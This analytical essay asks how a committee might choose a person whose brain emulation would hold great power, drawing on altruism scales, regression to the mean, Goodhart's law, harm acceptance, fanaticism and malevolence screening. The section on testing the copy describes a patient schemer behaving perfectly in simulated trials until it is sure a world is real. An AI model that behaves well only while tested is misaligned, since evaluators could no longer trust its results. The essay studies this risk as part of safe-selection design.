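These findings show only that certain brain features are correlated with generosity. *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the amygdala contributes to it. People with damage to one part of the amygdala had a steeper discounting curve, and differences in empathy, personality or number of friends could not explain this. But *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review of 32 brain-imaging studies, concludes that altruism depends on a network of regions across the brain.

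Even a real difference between groups may be little help in judging any one person. Suppose right amygdala size follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the average. An 8% difference is then 0.8 standard deviations. About one donor in five would have a smaller amygdala than the average person, and about one non-donor in five would have a larger one than the average donor. If 1 person in 10,000 would give a kidney to a stranger, and a committee picked everyone whose amygdala was larger than the average donor's, only about 1 in 4,000 of those people would be a potential donor.

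The true difference may also be smaller than 8%. In a simple comparison of 19 people with 20, a difference has to exceed about two thirds of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so a small study that finds a significant difference tends to overestimate it. And researchers can only learn what an impartial brain looks like by scanning people they already believe are impartial, usually because of something those people have done. If a committee already has a record of what a candidate has done, a scan adds little to it.

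### Testing the copy before giving it power

Researchers could test an emulation much more thoroughly than any living candidate. They could observe every simulated neuron, whereas a brain scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of real ones. They could also put the copy into an artificial world, let it believe that it controls a country's budget, and check how much it gives its brother. Then they could restart it from its saved state, as Salamon suggested, and repeat the test with a different budget or during a war.

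The committee could test the copy repeatedly and obtain figures that it could never obtain for a person. If the copy behaved well in 1,000 varied trials, the committee could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of situations like those. That is a strong result by the standards of psychology, but a ruler who makes 10,000 such decisions could still abuse its power about 30 times. The figure also applies only to situations like the ones tested, and no trial could reproduce a thousand years in office.

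A more basic problem is that the copy would remember applying, so it would know that the committee meant to test it. A patient schemer would behave perfectly in every world it woke up in until it was sure that one was real. Restarting the copy wouldn't help, because each run would begin with the same suspicion. The committee could avoid this by emulating someone whose brain was stored before anybody planned such tests, but that person would never have agreed to be tested.

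Consent is part of a larger ethical objection. If an emulation can feel as the original person did, she experiences every trial. The committee would deceive her about her whole situation, perhaps frighten her with invented emergencies, and then erase her memories of everything since the restart. Some people may think the erasure is no worse than forgetting an evening after drinking too much, because the saved state survives. That is harder to accept if the trial lasted ten years and she made friends in it. Simulated citizens detailed enough to fool her may also be able to suffer, and a trial that exposed her as a tyrant would do so by letting her tyrannise them.

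The original person could agree to all this before the scan. But we let volunteers leave an experiment when they change their minds, and a copy that doesn't know it is in an experiment can't ask to leave. A committee could run only short, painless trials, tell the copy about them, and let it live on afterwards in some harmless role whatever the result. I think that would be defensible, but the tests would be much less informative, because a copy that knows when it is being tested can choose to behave well only until the test ends.

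## How far selection could shift the trait

Even if every candidate answers honestly, the people a committee selects for scoring highest on impartial beneficence on the Oxford scale will be less impartial than their scores suggest. Their conduct will probably differ from the average even less than their opinions do.

### Regression to the mean

A very high score usually takes both a strong trait and some luck. Someone who scores 6.6 might have a true level of 6 and have answered on a generous day, or have a true level of 7 and have answered on a grumpy one. People at 6 far outnumber people at 7, so the lucky explanation is more likely. If all the high scorers took the test again, they would not all be lucky twice, and their average would drop back towards everyone else's. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When scores follow a bell curve, the size of the drop depends only on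 reliability:

expected true score above average = reliability × observed score above average

We can estimate the reliability from the factor loadings that Kahane and colleagues published for the five statements:

reliability = (sum of loadings)² / [(sum of loadings)² + sum of (1 − loading²)]

The squared sum of the loadings is the variation in the total score that the shared factor produces, and the other term is the variation it leaves unexplained. Among the 960 people in the first sample, the loadings add up to 2.96, which is 8.76 when squared. The unexplained parts add up to 3.16, so the reliability is 8.76 / (8.76 + 3.16), or about .73. In the second sample it is .72.

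This estimate could be too high or too low. The formula treats anything specific to one statement as error, including a settled view about favouring one's family, which the committee would want to know about. It also uses answers from a single sitting, so it doesn't count changes of mind from one week to the next as error.

If scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% average 2.67 SDs above the mean, which is about 6.8 out of 7. With a reliability of .73, about 1.9 SDs of that lead is likely to be real, so their true average is nearer 6.0. In most of the translations, reliability was between .5 and .7, so only 1.3 to 1.9 SDs of the lead would be real.

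Regression to the mean is also the simplest case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In the "regressional" way, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for noise. They argue that only a perfect measure would avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this form is the easiest to deal with, because we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to shrink each score towards the average. The correction would give the committee realistic expectations, but the same people would stay at the top because it shrinks every score in the same proportion.

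### From scores to conduct

A copied mind's behaviour matters more than its true score on a questionnaire. Suppose impartial beneficence correlates at .3 with some behaviour the committee wants, such as sharing public money fairly between compatriots and foreigners. The .3 is an assumption, since nobody has measured how people with different scores use great power. It is a little below the correlation of .40 with imaginary donations, and it may well be too high.

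The top 1% of scorers would then behave 0.8 SDs (0.3 × 2.67) more impartially than average. (A correlation with an actual score already includes the effect of measurement error, so we don't multiply by .73 as well.) The typical top scorer would behave more impartially than about 79% of people. But about one top scorer in five would behave less impartially than the average person, and only about one in 18 would be in the top 1% for behaviour.

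The table shows what stricter or looser selection would achieve if scores followed a bell curve even at the highest levels. All figures are in SDs above average.

| Group selected | Average score | Part likely to be real (reliability .73) | Behaviour (assumed correlation .3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.3 | 0.53 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.9 | 0.80 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.5 | 1.01 |
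| Top one in a million | 4.95 | 3.6 | 1.48 |

Stricter selection has quickly diminishing returns. Narrowing the choice from the top 1% to the top one in a million makes suitable people 10,000 times rarer but improves behaviour by only about 0.7 SDs. A more reliable questionnaire wouldn't help much. If psychologists could remove all the measurement error, the correlation would rise from .30 to about .35, and the top 1% would be 0.93 SDs above average in behaviour instead of 0.80. Selected people stand out less in behaviour than in questionnaire scores mostly because people who hold the same beliefs behave differently.

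Whether 0.8 SDs is enough depends on how partial people are to begin with. The mind that gave each of its one billion compatriots ten times an outsider's weight allocated them 59% of the world's resources. Suppose ten is the typical weight and each SD of impartiality divides it by three. A mind 0.8 SDs more impartial than average would use a weight of about 4.2 and allocate its compatriots 37%. If it weighed everyone equally, they would get 12.5%. With these invented figures, selection removes nearly half of the excess, which would help the other seven billion people a great deal, although the ruler would still be very partial.

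### Running out of scale

The last two rows of the table are beyond what the Oxford scale can measure. The maximum score is 7, which is only 2.8 SDs above the first sample's average of 3.75. If scores followed a true bell curve, a candidate would need 7.3 to reach the top 0.1%. Each score is also the average of five whole-number answers, so scores move in steps of 0.2 and everyone in the top 1% would score 6.6, 6.8 or 7.

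The expansive altruism scale has a lower ceiling. Its average is 4.4 and its SD is 1.1, so giving the top answer to all six statements puts someone only 2.4 SDs above average. On a bell curve, roughly 1% of people are at or above that point. If a million people took the test, about 10,000 would tie for first place, and the committee could not use their scores to rank them. Some might only just agree strongly with every statement, while others might hold far more altruistic views than any the statements describe.

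The problem is worse among the people a committee would most want to tell apart. The effective altruists who took the expansive altruism scale averaged 5.6 with an SD of 0.9, so the scale's maximum was 1.6 SDs above their average. Those who identified most strongly with the movement averaged 6.0, only about 1.3 SDs below the maximum.

Psychologists could raise the ceiling by writing statements that fewer people accept. The obvious way is to call for more extreme sacrifices, as the Oxford statements about legs and kidneys do, but the milder scale's advantage was that it avoided these. Records of conduct can better distinguish among people at the high end, because someone can give away 10%, 30% or 60% of their income.

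### Traits that move together

People who score high on one trait tend to differ on any trait correlated with it. If the relation is a straight line, and we measure both traits in SDs, then

expected shift in the second trait = correlation × shift in the selected score

In the sample of 282 Americans, for example, the average imaginary donation from a $100 bonus was about $32, with an SD of about $26, and donations correlated at .40 with impartial beneficence. The top 1% of scorers should therefore give 0.40 × 2.67, or 1.07, SDs more than average, for a total donation of about $59. By the same rule, they should be 0.9 SDs above average in empathic concern and 0.4 SDs above in accepting instrumental harm.

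Selecting on the score alone would also shift traits the committee might not expect. In two surveys with 534 American respondents, expansive altruism correlated at .33 with political liberalism and at −.18 with education. The top 1% of scorers would therefore be about 0.9 SDs more liberal than average and half an SD less educated. The researchers warned that the education result might not hold outside the online marketplace where they recruited. If it does hold, a committee that wants well-educated candidates will have to require education separately.

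### Asking for several traits at once

Each added requirement leaves fewer people to choose from. The surveys also measured effectiveness-focus, and the table shows how many people met the same cutoff on both scales.

| Lowest average allowed on both scales | Share of the 534 who qualified | Women among them | Open to changing career |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 46% | 48% |
| 4 | 49% | 43% | 63% |
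| 5 | 14% | 27% | 78% |
| 6 | 3% | 40% | 100% |

The last column looks encouraging, but its bottom figure comes from only seven people. The share of women fell sharply at a bar of 5, probably because men scored higher on effectiveness-focus and women only slightly higher on expansive altruism. (It rose again at 6, where just 15 people were left.)

Those 15 people are more than expected. The two scores correlated at .23, and if both had followed bell curves, little more than 1% of respondents should have averaged 6 or more on both scales, but nearly 3% did. Chance may explain some of the difference, and so may the habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements.

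When the committee needs a fixed number of finalists, selecting on more traits means setting a lower bar for each. Suppose it wants 100 people out of 10,000. If it selects on one trait, it can take the top 1%, who average 2.67 SDs above the mean. If it sets the same bar for two unrelated traits, it can require only the top 10% on each, and the finalists average 1.75 SDs above the mean on both. With three such traits the average falls to about 1.4 SDs, and with five to about 1.0. A committee might easily want five: fairness to foreigners, warmth at home, honesty, sound judgment and a reluctance to harm people. At the assumed correlation of .3, its finalists would behave only about 0.3 SDs better than average in each respect.

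Finding people who score high on several traits is easier when the traits are positively correlated and harder when they are negatively correlated. The committee could also recruit from a group that already has the traits it wants. A third of the effective altruists averaged 6 or more on both scales, about twelve times the share in the general public. But recruiting among them would also select for whatever else is unusual about them.

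### Why the pattern may break at the top

The arithmetic so far relies on the assumption that relations found among ordinary people continue in a straight line to the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant call the failure of this assumption "extremal" Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* compares it to extrapolating beyond the range of one's data rather than interpolating within it. It uses the example of choosing basketball players by height alone to illustrate the milder, regressional kind. Height helps, so a team that knew nothing else would do well to pick tall people. But the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.

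Manheim and Garrabrant describe how a relation can fail at the extreme because researchers used a simplified model that left out a curve too slight to notice in the range they observed. The correlations with empathy and donations come from 282 people, of whom only about three can have been in the top 1%. If donations rose with the score up to 5 and then levelled off, the correlation would look much the same, but the committee would be choosing among people whose higher scores no longer went with larger donations.

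A scale may understate extreme scores, but the relation between two traits can also change. Impartial beneficence is generally weakly linked with acceptance of instrumental harm, but the link seems to be strong among moral philosophers. Philosophers in the top 1% for impartial beneficence should be 2 SDs above other philosophers in accepting such harm, rather than the 0.4 SDs that the weak link would predict. Law and colleagues found that effective altruists were also more willing than other people to accept it, but organ donors were not. The traits that accompany impartial beneficence therefore seem to depend on where the committee finds its candidates.

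A correlation between two traits can also fail when people reach the limit of what is possible. Among ordinary people, those who do more for strangers may also do more for their parents, because both take kindness and neither takes much of the week. But a week has only about 112 waking hours, and someone who spends 100 of them on strangers has 12 left for everyone else. A committee that selected strongly enough for devotion to strangers would find people at that limit, where spending more time on strangers leaves less for family.

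Selecting hard for high scores may fail to improve the trait or may make it worse, depending on the errors in the measure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account that doesn't require the gap to be independent of the goal. It is more relevant here because how much people overrate their own impartiality may well be related to how impartial they are.

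Suppose that 200 people in a population of 100,000 score higher than almost anyone else, on a questionnaire that can distinguish very high scores, because extreme doctrines attract them rather than because they care about strangers. They would hardly affect any correlation in an ordinary survey. But if the committee set a bar that 1% of everyone else could pass, they would make up 17% of those who passed, and at a bar that only 0.1% of the others could pass, they would make up 67%. Raising the bar would therefore cancel much of the benefit of selection if these people are otherwise average, and would leave the committee with a worse result than choosing at random if they are dangerous.

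Manheim and Garrabrant's other two mechanisms involve people who change the score. In "causal" Goodhart, somebody raises the measure without furthering the goal, as when a teacher trains students in test-taking skills. A committee that put its candidates through a course on impartial ethics would run this risk. In "adversarial" Goodhart, other people use the measure to pursue their own aims, as the fakers do.

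### Avoiding the worst instead of finding the best

One could argue that the committee only needs someone who won't be a disaster, not the most impartial person alive. A mind with sole power could be so destructive that avoiding a tyrant matters far more than getting a superb ruler instead of a decent one. The committee might still be able to use a score to screen out most of the worst candidates, even if it is too crude to identify the best.

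If scores and behaviour are normally distributed with the assumed correlation of .3, rejecting the bottom half of scorers would remove about 80% of the people whose behaviour is in the worst 1%. Their share of the pool would fall from 1% to 0.4%. Choosing only from the top 1% of scorers would reduce it to about 0.05%, so strict selection is also the better way to avoid disasters if the relationship between score and behaviour is linear. The case for looser selection depends on doubting that it is.

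That distrust seems justified, given how few top scorers anyone has studied. As a compromise, the committee could hold a lottery among the top 10%. The 200 people drawn to extreme doctrines in the example would make up 2% of that group, compared with 17% of the group that passed the 1% bar. The committee would keep about two thirds of the expected improvement in behaviour, 0.53 SDs instead of 0.80. If it rejected only the bottom half, it would keep less than a third and would copy someone close to average, including in their favouritism.

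The reply is also weak because the worst candidates may not score low on impartial beneficence. Psychopathic traits were almost unrelated to that score, with a correlation of −.09. If that correlation extends to the most psychopathic 1% of people, rejecting the lower half of candidates on impartial beneficence would remove about 60% of them, only slightly more than the 50% that random rejection would remove. Psychopathic traits correlated at .30 with acceptance of instrumental harm, so by the same calculation, rejecting the half of candidates who accept it most would remove about 80% of them.

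## Acceptance of harm, fanaticism and other traits that may come with impartiality

A template who cares about everyone could still be dangerous because of what else she believes or wants. The clearest warning is a survey by Law and colleagues that compared effective altruists with organ donors and with controls from the general public. The effective altruists scored 0.96 SDs higher than the controls on acceptance of instrumental harm, and 1.18 SDs higher than the donors. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average effective altruist accepts such harm more readily than about 83% of the controls and 88% of the donors.

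Law and colleagues made no prediction about this and call the analysis exploratory. They found the result striking because the movement's founding texts explicitly reject harming a few people to benefit many. The effective altruists may differ from the donors partly because a larger share of the effective altruists were men. But differences of about one standard deviation are large for this kind of research and very unlikely to be due to chance.

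### The four statements about harm

In paraphrase, the Oxford scale's statements about instrumental harm are:

- **Harming one:** It is right to harm an innocent person if this is a necessary means to helping several other innocent people.
- **Oppression:** If political oppression for a short, limited period is the only way to ensure the people's overall well-being and happiness, then it should be used.
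- **Torture:** It is permissible to torture an innocent person if this is necessary to get information that would stop a bomb from killing hundreds.
- **Collateral damage:** Innocent people sometimes have to die as collateral damage, if more people are saved overall.

Few people have to decide such things, but a copied mind that governed a society might do so regularly, and it would judge for itself whether the harm was necessary. If it expected people's happiness to last for millions of years, it might consider a century of oppression short.

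However, someone can score fairly high on harm without being a tyrant. The 282 Americans in the second sample of Kahane and colleagues averaged 3.31. If the controls in the later survey were similar, the effective altruists averaged about 4.5, which is only slightly on the side of agreement. Someone could get that score by answering 7 on collateral damage, 6 on torture, 3 on harming one person to help others and 2 on oppression. Almost anyone who thinks a modern war can be just has to accept some collateral damage.

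The answer about oppression probably matters most in a ruler, but the score is a poor guide to it. The factor that the four statements share accounts for only 18–20% of the variation in answers about oppression, compared with 53–62% for collateral damage. Kahane and colleagues also dropped two statements that a committee choosing a ruler would want to include. One was that individuals' freedom should be restricted when the greater good requires it. The other was that it is acceptable to jail an innocent person if letting him go would certainly cause deadly riots. They had sensible statistical reasons, and they thought the statement about freedom was less fundamental because it concerned politics rather than acute harm. The committee should restore both statements and read each answer separately.

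### How closely harm goes with impartiality

Selecting people for wide concern may also select for acceptance of harm, depending on which measure the committee uses. For each measure, the table gives its correlation with the instrumental harm score, how far above average its top 1% of scorers are expected to be on that score, and its correlation with approval of sacrificing one person in trolley-style dilemmas.

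| Measure | Correlation with instrumental harm | Expected harm score of the top 1% | Correlation with approving a sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial beneficence | .14 | 0.4 SDs above average | .21 |
| Expansive altruism | .02 | 0.05 SDs above average | .08 |
| Effectiveness-focus | .34 | 0.9 SDs above average | .31 |

A committee that selected for expansive altruism alone would hardly change its candidates' acceptance of harm. Selecting for effectiveness-focus is riskier, which makes sense because agreeing with its statements means being willing to pass over one group to help a larger one, even if that seems unfair. Effectiveness-focus probably explains part of the effective altruists' result. In the study that introduced the scale, they averaged 6.0 on effectiveness-focus and the general public averaged 4.4, a difference of about 1.5 SDs. At a correlation of .34, that difference would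 raise their acceptance of harm by about half an SD, roughly half of what Law and colleagues found.

The figure of .21 for impartial beneficence is more worrying than the .14 beside it. Kahane and colleagues gave people three dilemmas similar to the footbridge dilemma, and those who scored higher on impartial beneficence tended to think the sacrifice less wrong. The instrumental harm score predicted these judgments only slightly better (.32), and the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. The researchers were puzzled because their earlier work had found no such link. They suggested that it might matter whether a dilemma asks what "you" should do or what "Adam" should do.

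Even so, many people combine wide concern with a refusal to harm. Kahane and colleagues classed 117 of the 282 Americans as high on impartial beneficence. Of those, 67 were low on instrumental harm and 50 were high on it. A committee could therefore exclude people who accept harm and still have more than half of the high scorers to choose from.

### Callousness and theory

People may accept harm because they don't mind it or because an argument has persuaded them. Among ordinary Americans, the first explanation has some support. Acceptance of instrumental harm correlated at .30 with psychopathic traits, which Kahane and colleagues measured with statements including one about having no concern for life's losers. It correlated at −.16 with empathic concern, at −.19 with identification with all humanity and at −.21 with support for protecting the environment. People who accepted harm were also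 slightly more conservative, socially and economically (.18 for each).

This explanation doesn't fit the effective altruists. At a correlation of .30, psychopathic traits could account for their harm scores only if the group were more than three SDs above the controls in those traits, which is hard to believe of people who report giving away so much of their income. More likely, many effective altruists accept harm for theoretical reasons, as utilitarian philosophers do.

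Someone who reluctantly accepts harm because of a moral theory is more pleasant to be around than a psychopath, and one could hope to argue him out of his view. But he might do as much damage if he had power. A callous ruler harms people when it suits him and may lose interest when it doesn't, but a ruler with a theory has a reason to harm people whenever he calculates that it would do more good overall. He may also feel terrible about it and take his distress as proof that he isn't doing it for himself.

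### Whether people would act on these opinions

Law and colleagues caution that they measured giving and helping, so they can't say whether people who agree with the harm statements would do anything harmful. They also point out that effective altruism has its roots in consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Some respondents may have agreed with the harm statements to show that they were consistent consequentialists, without intending to torture anyone.

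Each statement describes a situation in which harm leads to more good. A student who has discussed the ticking bomb in a seminar may answer 6 because she has accepted the terms of the example, and still think that no real government should ever torture, since real interrogators are never so sure that they have the right person or that the bomb exists. The scores have a correlation of .32 with the three dilemmas, so they account for only about 10% of the variation in how wrong people think each sacrifice is, and they probably predict actions even less well.

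But ordinary conduct is also poor evidence that someone would never act on such opinions, because hardly anyone gets the chance. A chemistry teacher who believes in temporary oppression will not oppress anyone, but the belief may matter much more if his copy governs a country.

A little evidence comes from people who have held real power. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) cites a finding by Gallagher and Allen that US presidents with higher ratings for altruism were less likely to use military force. This is mildly encouraging, though there have been few presidents, and altruism as a personality trait is closer to everyday kindness than to impartial beneficence.

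I would treat a high harm score as a reason to question a candidate closely, and a very high one as a reason to choose somebody else. The interviewers should ask who would decide that the harm was necessary, and who could stop it. A candidate who says an independent court should decide has a safer opinion than one who would trust her own judgment, even if both gave the same answers to the four harm questions.

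### Fanaticism

A belief in harming people for a good cause is more dangerous in someone who can't imagine being wrong about the cause. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that David Althaus co-wrote, defines fanaticism by what it calls the "fanatical triad":

- absolute certainty about facts and morals;
- a belief that one's own side is sacred and its opponents are evil beyond redemption;
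- a readiness to do anything for the cause, however violent.

Selection by questionnaire may favour the first of these. To score 7 on impartial beneficence, a candidate has to agree strongly with five statements that many people reject. Someone who has thought hard about all five and finds them fairly convincing may answer 5 or 6. If the committee chose the highest scorer, it would tend to prefer the candidate with fewer doubts.

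An impartial person could still become a fanatic, even though she doesn't favour any group. In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, Katsafanas connects fanaticism with groups whose members belong because they share a commitment to certain sacred values. People who treat equal concern for everyone as sacred could form such a group, and might then come to despise those who spend money on their own children while strangers die.

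A record of sacrifice wouldn't rule out fanaticism. Psyche's *How Nietzsche’s insights can help fight fanaticism* says that fanatics often risk their own lives, as well as other people's, for their goals. Such a person could easily agree with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale's statements about losing a leg or a kidney.

Althaus expects fanaticism to matter more as technology makes people richer. Many political disagreements today are about means, such as how to create jobs, and evidence can help settle them. In a world of abundance, the remaining disagreements may be about ultimate values. Fanatics' values may be locked in, leaving no room for change, trade or compromise. In a discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one of the authors argues that the values of whoever holds power matter most, and that superintelligence might make the imbalance of power almost infinite.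 The same author accepts that no single factor fully explains any historical atrocity, and counts political and economic instability among the other causes.

A reader who commented on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that danger can also come from confident, systematic worldviews whose followers see them as rational, universal and benevolent. The reader's example was the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported by providing intelligence, in the name of freedom. A mind convinced it was acting for all of humanity could have the same confidence without any hatred.

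The evidence about actual altruists is reassuring. Effective altruists and organ donors both showed more concern than controls for political opponents, and even for murderers and terrorists, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that opponents are beyond redemption. The study that introduced the expansive altruism scale also measured how willing 96 business-school recruits were to look for evidence against their own opinions. This kind of open-mindedness had almost no correlation with expansive altruism (.05) and a slight one with effectiveness-focus (.24). People who had pledged a tenth of their income to charity were more open-minded than the general public.

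Since these are averages, they don't rule out a few fanatics at the top. The committee could ask every candidate how confident she is in her moral views and what would change her mind. I would choose someone who thinks impartial beneficence is probably right over someone who is certain of it, even if the second had given away more money.

### Malevolent traits

Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who care about no cause except themselves. They define malevolence by four overlapping traits that psychologists call "dark". Machiavellianism is a willingness to manipulate others for one's own ends, and narcissism is an inflated sense of importance and a craving for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with impulsiveness, and sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. Althaus and Baumann find signs of these traits in Hitler, Mao and Stalin, who personally ordered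 or watched the torture of their victims.

Dark traits tend to go with less altruism, humility and honesty, so selecting people who are truly impartial should make malevolence rarer. But some malevolent people are very good at looking impartial. According to Althaus and Baumann, many dictators presented themselves, often successfully, as selfless visionaries working tirelessly for the greater good.

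Standard tests may miss the most dangerous people. Psychologists mostly diagnose people who have committed crimes or whose lives have gone wrong, and the most dangerous people have enough self-control to avoid both. One widely used psychopathy checklist has 20 items in two groups. The first covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the second covers impulsiveness, anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think someone who scores high on the first and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both. The first person would also have a lower total score, so a committee that rejected people by total score might accept the more dangerous person and reject the other.

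Althaus and Baumann discuss brain emulation directly. They consider it crucial to screen people for malevolence before emulating them, especially the first few, who might have great power over everything that followed. They say the same of anyone whose feedback engineers use to train a powerful AI. For this they want "manipulation-proof" measures, meaning tests that a clever and malevolent person can't easily cheat. No such test exists yet, and each of their suggestions has a weakness:

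- Former colleagues and friends could describe the candidate, but he may have charmed or bribed them.
- Performance tests could hide what they are measuring, but the few that exist seem to have low validity.
- Brain scans might reveal pleasure at the sight of someone in pain, but researchers would have to develop the method on diagnosed psychopaths, who are unlike the ones who avoid diagnosis.

The most practical model they mention is the security clearance. Before giving someone access to top-secret material, governments already interview the person's former spouses, colleagues and neighbours and review the person's medical records. Many people accept this scrutiny when the stakes are high, though they wouldn't for an ordinary job.

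Excluding a rare type of person is easier than finding one. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test catches 90% of them but also wrongly rejects 10% of everyone else. It leaves 10 malevolent candidates among 8,920, so their share falls from 1% to about 0.1%. The test also rejects 990 people who aren't malevolent, but the committee can accept this because it needs only one template. If the test caught only half of the malevolent candidates, their share would still fall to about 0.6%, though those who remained would be the best at hiding their malevolence.

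On genetic selection, Althaus and Baumann recommend removing the extremes of dark traits instead of minimising them in everyone. Someone who trusts everybody is easy to exploit, and a little cunning may help a politician. The same seems true of templates, because a mind that doesn't understand how manipulators think could be tricked into giving away its power.

Their essay also supports looking for candidates instead of holding a contest. A person chosen for office by lot is as likely to be malevolent as anyone else, so a lottery may be better than a competition that favours the ruthless.

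Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to most of the broader dangers on their list, such as arms races and damaged institutions, "fairly weak". They also admit that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. They warn that governments and political rivals could use a malevolence test to brand their opponents as psychopaths. But the case for screening templates doesn't depend much on history, because hardly anyone would want a sadist's mind to run the world, even if they doubt that malevolent leaders caused past disasters.

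### Public distrust of impartial people

Even a kind and honest template might have trouble governing if nobody trusted her. Everett, Faber and colleagues studied this in *The costs of being consequentialist*, which reports four experiments with about 2,000 participants. Participants read about people who had faced a moral dilemma and either made the choice that did the most good overall or refused to. Some dilemmas were about harming one person to save several, and others were about helping strangers instead of someone close. Participants then rated how moral and trustworthy each person was and said whether they would want that person in roles such as friend, spouse or political leader.

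Participants thought people who accepted instrumental harm were less moral and less trustworthy, entrusted them with less money in an economic game, and preferred others for every kind of role. Impartial beneficence counted against people less, and its effect depended on the role. Participants preferred a friend or spouse who put close people first, but had no such preference when choosing a political leader.

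This makes sense, because a wife who gives the family's savings to strangers has let down people who were counting on her, whereas citizens don't expect to be the president's favourites, and most of them would be worse off if he had any. Law and colleagues add that people often admire and trust those who show concern for distant strangers, particularly when nobody closer has to go without. Distrust therefore seems a serious objection to a template who accepts harm, but a much weaker one to a template who is only impartial.

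However, participants were judging humans who lived among other humans. They might feel differently about a copied mind that they could never vote out, and relatives of the person it was copied from might have their own complaints. Resisting such a mind could be dangerous, because a ruler that accepts temporary oppression would then have a reason to use it.

### Equal concern with a mistaken theory of welfare

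Someone can count everyone equally and still be wrong about what is good for them. Suppose a template believes that only pleasure matters. Given enough power, her copy might offer everyone a drug that made them permanently content but unable to care about anything else. If she is wrong, her copy will have harmed everyone equally while being fully impartial.

Such a mistake could easily be worse than favouritism. In an earlier example, a mind gave each of its one billion compatriots ten times the weight of each of seven billion outsiders. The compatriots each received 4.7 times an equal share, a gain of 2.2 doublings, and the outsiders each received 0.47 of an equal share, a loss of 1.1 doublings. If every doubling does the same amount of good, the average person loses

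(7 × 1.09 − 1 × 2.23) / 8 = 0.67 doublings.

Everyone would lose the same amount if the mind destroyed 37% of the world's resources and divided the rest equally. So an impartial ruler who wasted 40% of those resources on a mistaken idea of welfare would do slightly more damage than this very parochial one, who wasted nothing. A ruler whose theory led her to harm people would do far more damage.

Favouritism might protect against some mistakes. A father who believes in a harsh new method of education may give it up when he sees his own daughter crying. A mind that cares equally about a billion children but knows none of them may keep using the method because it sees only that test scores have risen.

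Few people have done more than Peter Singer to promote concern for distant strangers. But Kahane and colleagues report that in 2017 disability activists stopped him from speaking to an effective altruism club in Canada, because he thinks it is sometimes right to kill a severely disabled newborn baby. His conclusion depends partly on an estimate of how good such a child's life would be. If that estimate is too low, caring equally about everyone will not correct it.

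A good reply is that an impartial ruler doesn't have to act on any theory of welfare. She could divide resources fairly and let people decide what to do with them, so that a mistaken idea of the good life would harm mainly those who chose it. This works well for adults, but someone would still have to decide for animals and babies, who can't choose. The ruler would also need the humility to leave people alone when she was sure they were making a mistake.

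The mistake might also last a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI could let extremely stable institutions pursue almost any set of values. It also mentions that emulation could preserve whole minds, which people could then ask about later choices. A committee could therefore preserve people with very different ideas of welfare and require the ruler to consult them. Their advice would help only if the ruler was willing to change her mind or the advisers had the power to stop her.

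A refusal to harm people is valuable here even if utilitarians are right that harm is sometimes justified. Someone who won't torture or oppress anybody will sometimes fail to do the most good, but her mistakes about welfare will do less damage because she won't do those things to carry out her plans. A ruler who accepts instrumental harm has to be right about welfare, the facts and what is necessary, all at once.

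### Organ donors as an alternative

Studies of people who have given an organ to a stranger suggest that wide concern doesn't have to come with any of these traits. In the survey by Law and colleagues, donors scored about 0.2 SDs below the controls on instrumental harm (1.18 minus 0.96), a difference small enough to be due to chance. The earlier study by Amormino and colleagues also found that donors were no more willing than other people to accept such harm.

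If harm scores in both groups vary as much as they did among Kahane's Americans, about one in three effective altruists averages 5 or more, compared with about one in 20 donors. The donors also value reciprocity and property rights more than the effective altruists do. Law and colleagues suggest that donors may have more varied outlooks because they share an act, not a philosophy. If so, a group of donors would be less likely to share one mistaken theory.

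The findings about donors call for caution because both studies were small and some of the same people may have taken part in each. The donors' stronger group loyalty could be a drawback in a ruler. They also had lower Oxford impartiality scores than the effective altruists, though they had done more than most people to show that their impartiality was sincere. The committee doesn't have to choose between the two groups. About two thirds of effective altruists would pass a rule excluding anyone who averaged 5 or more on harm, if they answered honestly.

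The committee also shouldn't simply look for the lowest harm score, because governing involves some harm to innocent people. A quarantine keeps healthy travellers from their families, and an army that defends a city may kill civilians by accident. A mind that answered 1 to all four statements might let an epidemic spread because it refused to lock anyone in. The donors probably averaged about 3, so most of them don't seem to hold such an absolute view. The committee could look among them for someone who would order the quarantine but not the torture.

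## Who would volunteer, who would choose, and whether the trait would last

The committee can copy only people who agree to have their brains scanned. Even a strong candidate, such as a kidney donor who would order a quarantine but never torture anyone, could refuse. Those who agree may differ from everyone else in ways that an impartiality score doesn't reveal.

### The people who would volunteer

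The first scans will probably destroy the brain, and the first copies may not work, so volunteers will tend to be unusually tolerant of risk. Some of them may later try to make themselves more intelligent by trial and error, making random changes to their emulation, keeping the versions that think better and repeating the process. Most random changes to a brain make it worse, so this would create many damaged copies, and only someone who wasn't horrified by that would do it. Both the risks of scanning and this method of self-improvement favour people who worry little about what might happen to their own values.

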